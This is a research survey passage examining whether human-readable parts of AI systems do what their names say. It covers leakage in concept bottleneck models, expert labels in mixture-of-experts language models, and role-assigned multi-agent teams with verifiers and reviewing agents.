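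## Current models whose parts carry human-readable names, 2020 to 2026

A ViperGPT program is readable because its functions have names such as `find`. In other current designs, the named part is a number inside a network, a sub-network, or one of several language models that work together. As with module networks, we can ask of each of these designs whether its structure expresses the task, whether each part does what it is named for, and whether the answer depends only on the named parts.

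### Concept bottleneck models

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues presented the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It first scores each concept on a fixed list, then computes its answer from those scores. A model that identifies birds might score "red beak" and "long tail" and derive the species from those scores. Takemura and colleagues describe the design's purpose as letting people correct the scores as well as read them. If the model has missed a red beak, someone can set that score to 1 and get a new answer.

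Training usually includes correct labels for the concepts, which rule out many reasoning shortcuts. But a concept's score can fall on the right side of 0.5 every time and still carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model for recognising whether a person is male, whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

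Suppose the training pictures come in four equally common kinds, and the scores are as follows.

| Picture | Score for "young" | Rounded score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| young, team name visible | 0.9 | 1 | male |
| young, no team name | 0.7 | 1 | female |
| older, team name visible | 0.3 | 0 | male |
| older, no team name | 0.1 | 0 | female |

The model correctly identifies who is young in every picture. Age doesn't help tell male from female here, since half of the young people and half of the older ones are male. Yet a flexible second stage can get every answer right by answering "male" when the score for "young" is 0.9 or 0.3 and "female" when it is 0.7 or 0.1. Anyone who reads "young: 0.9" above the answer "male" will think that age contributed to the answer.

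Correcting scores by hand can also cause errors. If someone changes a young woman's "young" score from 0.7 to 1 to confirm that she is young, the second stage will probably switch its answer to "male", because 1 is closest to 0.9, the score that went with "male" in training.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, called task leakage, by the condition

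`I(score; answer) > I(true concept; answer)`

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the score settles a fifty-fifty question, which is worth 1 bit, and the person's true age group is worth 0 bits. Leakage between concepts is similar: the score for one concept reveals more about another than the true labels would.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage would stop the leak in this example, but it would also reduce the model to guessing. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that does this rounding. It also describes concept embedding models, which give each concept a richer representation to gain accuracy but tend to leak more. It cites two 2021 papers, by Mahinpei and colleagues and by Margeloiu and colleagues, on the damage leakage does to interpretation and to corrections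 by hand.

If the list of concepts lacks something the task requires, the model can lower its training error by putting the missing information into the scores for other concepts. In the same way, when module networks had no module for "longest", `find` returned only the longest touchdown.

Leakage doesn't directly lower accuracy, so it has to be measured separately. The 2025 paper with the basketball example orders the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. It then compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the answer, and counts any advantage of the learned ones as leakage. In the example, the true concept predicts the answer with 50% accuracy and the learned score with 100%. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure based on information and tested it mainly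 on synthetic data. The stability of its results depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information, so any single leakage figure calls for caution.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two existing measures for four designs, each from a single training run. Zero means no leakage.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
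| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The paper explains that ECBM, whose result in the last row looks best, predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The concepts have nothing to leak because the answer doesn't depend on them. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only for a model with no side path around its concepts. Several published designs have such a path, since their second stage receives an unrestricted representation of the input along with the concept scores.

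Designers have also put concept bottlenecks into language models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) cites one example, a language model for designing proteins. The argument about scores doesn't depend on the input being an image, so language models would need the same measurements.

### Experts in language models

Many current language models are mixtures of experts. In some of their layers, a small network called the router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The main purpose is to save computation. After training, researchers look at the text that activates an expert and give it a label such as "medical", since nobody assigns the experts their subjects beforehand.

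The first of the three questions hardly applies here, because the router chooses experts separately for every token in every such layer, and the resulting list isn't a plan to compare with the user's question. It is more useful to test whether an expert's label predicts what that expert does.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that it does. It tested 30 randomly chosen experts from three layers of the open model OLMoE, with 20 prompts for each. Every prompt contained a word that should activate the expert, according to its label, and the label also predicted which word the expert should promote. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the predicted word in its layer, or at least among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, 80% of the time the router didn't select it at all.

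The labels are clearly informative about when an expert is active. The evidence about what the expert contributes is weaker. OLMoE activates eight experts per layer for each token, so ranking in the top eight may show little more than that the router chose the expert. The test also measures an expert's direct contribution to the output, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

Removal experiments give mixed results. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports disabling an expert associated with medical text in a model designed for the study. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. The drop is large and in the expected direction, but a single prompt can't show that the expert matters more for medicine than for other subjects.

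*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested whether removing an expert linked to a concept harms the model's handling of that concept more than removing an unlinked one. For each of several concepts, such as religion and clock time, it removed one expert that the model had selected for that concept, and separately removed a matched expert with no such link. Across 64 prompts per concept, removing the linked expert didn't reliably do more harm. For clock time, the model was 99.98% certain before any removal, which left little room for a drop. The paper suggests that the model may compensate for one missing expert, and that removing a whole sequence of experts across layers would be a better test.

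A different explanation is that the expert is the wrong unit to label. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that individual neurons specialise. Neurons for a given domain are more common in certain experts, which would explain why the router selects those experts more often for that domain. But neurons for different domains overlap, and no clear boundary separates a medical expert from a legal one. A label would then describe a tendency of the expert, and removing the expert would also remove many functions not covered by the label.

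A large effect from removal doesn't confirm a label either. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) removed three experts from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 59.86, compared with 8.71 after the removal of three other experts. The damage affected ordinary encyclopedia text, so these experts seem to do something the model needs in general. The comparison is uneven, because the three vital experts were in early layers and the other three were in the last.

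The answer also depends on more than the labelled experts. Each layer adds its output to a running representation that later layers take as input, so information can bypass any expert. This is one way a model could still work without its "religion" expert.

### Teams of agents with assigned roles

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records how four language-model agents calculated the hours a painter has left when 5 of 12 rooms are finished and each takes 7 hours. The Math Solver multiplied the 7 remaining rooms by 7 hours and got 49. The Mathematical Analyst subtracted 35 hours from 84 and got 49. The Programming Expert wrote a program that returned 49, and the Inspector checked the calculation and returned 49. Without the Mathematical Analyst, the answer was still 49. Each agent had reached the whole answer, although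 their names suggest a division of labour.

Designers have good reasons to divide work among roles. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a planner does most of the reasoning, so the executor only has to turn a step such as opening a web page's "Contributors" section into a click. Barrak argues in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) that clear roles and saved records let people trace an error to the agent that made it.

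Role prompts change what agents do. *ExRole* (2026) had every agent play every role at different points in a conversation. An agent's choice of actions depended mainly on its role, with differences between roles 48 to 60 times as large as those between agents in the same role. This does not show whether the division of labour improves the answers.

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested teams of three agents, a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, on competition mathematics and science problems. In one version they deleted the role instructions and told all three agents to continue the work. Most of the specialisation disappeared, but the teams' first submitted answers were no less accurate.

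The roles mattered after a wrong answer. An evaluator that knew the solution judged each submission and gave a hint if it was wrong, but the team could submit only when the Reviewer approved. Reviewers with role instructions often withheld approval, so their teams got less feedback and corrected fewer mistakes. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced a submission in every round, one model's rate of recovery from a wrong first answer rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. At equal numbers of verdicts, teams with and without roles differed by about one percentage point, so the harm came from the Reviewer's power to hold back an answer. A cautious Reviewer might still be worth having in real applications where no evaluator knows the solution.

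They also tried to enforce the roles by giving the Planner an output format with no field for an answer. The Planner could still do calculations inside its plan, and they missed their target for preventing this. Between 8% and 17% of runs used up their allowed attempts at a valid message, and overall accuracy did not improve. Restricting what neural modules could pass on had also failed to fully determine what each module did.

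Other evidence on how much roles matter is mixed. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) took a system that had learned both its roles and the connections between agents, and replaced one or the other with a set from a different domain. On most datasets, the wrong roles did much more damage than the wrong connections. But *MasHost Builds It All* (2025) shows agents with roles unrelated to the task answering mathematics and programming questions well. Perhaps an unsuitable role does little harm when the question is easy enough for a capable model to answer alone.

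### Whether later agents use earlier work

In most such teams, the last agent sees the original question, so it can answer without using the other agents' work. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) gives its Solver the question along with a plan that three other agents have written, criticised and refined. The prompt says that the plan may be wrong and tells the Solver to ignore it if it isn't useful. A right answer after a good plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan led to the answer.

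In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested what a plan contributes by comparing plans with shuffled words from the task's policy documents. Both texts had the same number of words, so prompt length could not explain a difference. On customer-service tasks, the success rate was 7.17 percentage points higher with real plans than with shuffled words, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. This shows that agents use the content of a good plan, but people or software had prepared these plans before the run, so the experiment did not test whether a planner agent would supply one.

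Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, varied the message one agent passed to a second while keeping the second agent's own evidence the same. They hid the message, showed it, or reversed its conclusion. Reversing a correct conclusion lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark tested, and correcting a wrong one raised it, so the second agent does use the message.

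The second agent sometimes relies too much on the first agent's message. Of 2,667 items that it could answer correctly by itself, it got 297, or 11.1%, wrong after reading the message. In the worst combination, the rate was 32%. Gong and colleagues checked 82 of these reversals and found that the second agent had copied the first agent's wrong answer in 77. Relabelling the message as unverified output from a tool made no detectable difference, so the sender's title seems to matter less than the message's conclusion. Hiding all messages lowered accuracy by more than 20 points where the first agent was right, so it isn't a solution.

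A record of such a run can look like a proper review because the second agent cites the right evidence, even though it then gives the first agent's answer. Single models show a related weakness when they write out a structured intermediate result before answering. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) altered these intermediate results and found that they influence the answer but don't reliably determine it.

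### Whether checkers check

Zhang and colleagues also tested a verifier, which decides at the end whether to accept a result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. This cut the share of runs that ended with a wrong result accepted from 57% to 21%, but the word "verified" would still mislead a reader in about one run in five. The verifier read at most the last eight messages and couldn't look at the database, so it couldn't directly confirm that, say, a refund had gone through.

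In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that judge other people's reports. In one test, an agent acting as area chair for a scientific conference recommended whether to accept a paper, and a second agent acting as program chair made the decision. Both could read the paper. Three reviews opposed the real conference's decision in general terms, and one supported it with specific points from the paper.

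Across eight models, the final decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of these decisions may reflect an honest reading of the paper, since the conference's decision isn't necessarily right. Xie and colleagues also had the models decide from the paper alone. Compared with that baseline, seeing the reviews raised the rate of siding with the majority by 17 percentage points on average, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 5.

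Instructions to weigh the arguments rather than count votes reduced the 48% to 28%. But even when instructed to decide independently, the program chair agent agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 cases, so it rarely acted as a further check.

The agents did much better when they could look up the answer. In simulated court cases, the agent acting as judge had the correct record and repeated a false statement about the case's history in only 2.9% of rulings. Agents summarising evidence for a parliamentary committee left out both of a witness's stated limitations in 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model. A title such as "judge" or "chair" is therefore a poor guide to which of its duties an agent will carry out.

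### Who gets the blame

Barrak compared the answer after each of the three stages (Planner, Executor and Critic) with the correct one. If all three answers were wrong, he attributed the failure to the Planner. He concludes that planning errors cause most of the failures that the pipeline can't repair, but his rule partly guarantees this result. The Executor and the Critic also saw the question and might have made the same mistake without a Planner. The "Planner" in this study proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, so the record contains no plan to check against the question.

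Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the three roles scored at most 1.1 percentage points higher than one copy working alone. The three copies scored 93.5%, 99.2% and 85.2% on the three benchmarks, and the single copy scored 92.4%, 99.2% and 84.5%.

A more reliable way to assign responsibility is to change one agent and run the system again. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents that Matter*, and also tested whether a language model could predict the outcome from the record instead. On a planning task in Minecraft, the model's predictions about removing agents were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because it expected the remaining agents to succeed when they failed, so a readable record evidently isn't enough to work out which agents mattered.

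The results also depend on whether an agent is removed or the model behind it is replaced. Removing the agent that hands out subtasks can stop the whole system, which makes that agent look indispensable. Replacing its model keeps the role in place, and importance is then spread more evenly over the team.

Lu and colleagues replaced the models behind the roles in a team of medical consultation agents, one at a time. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered the team's medical ethics score by 0.08 and its diagnostic accuracy by 0.01, which fits the role's name. Replacing the Specialist's model raised the ethics score by 0.06 and slightly lowered accuracy, which nobody could have predicted from the role's name.
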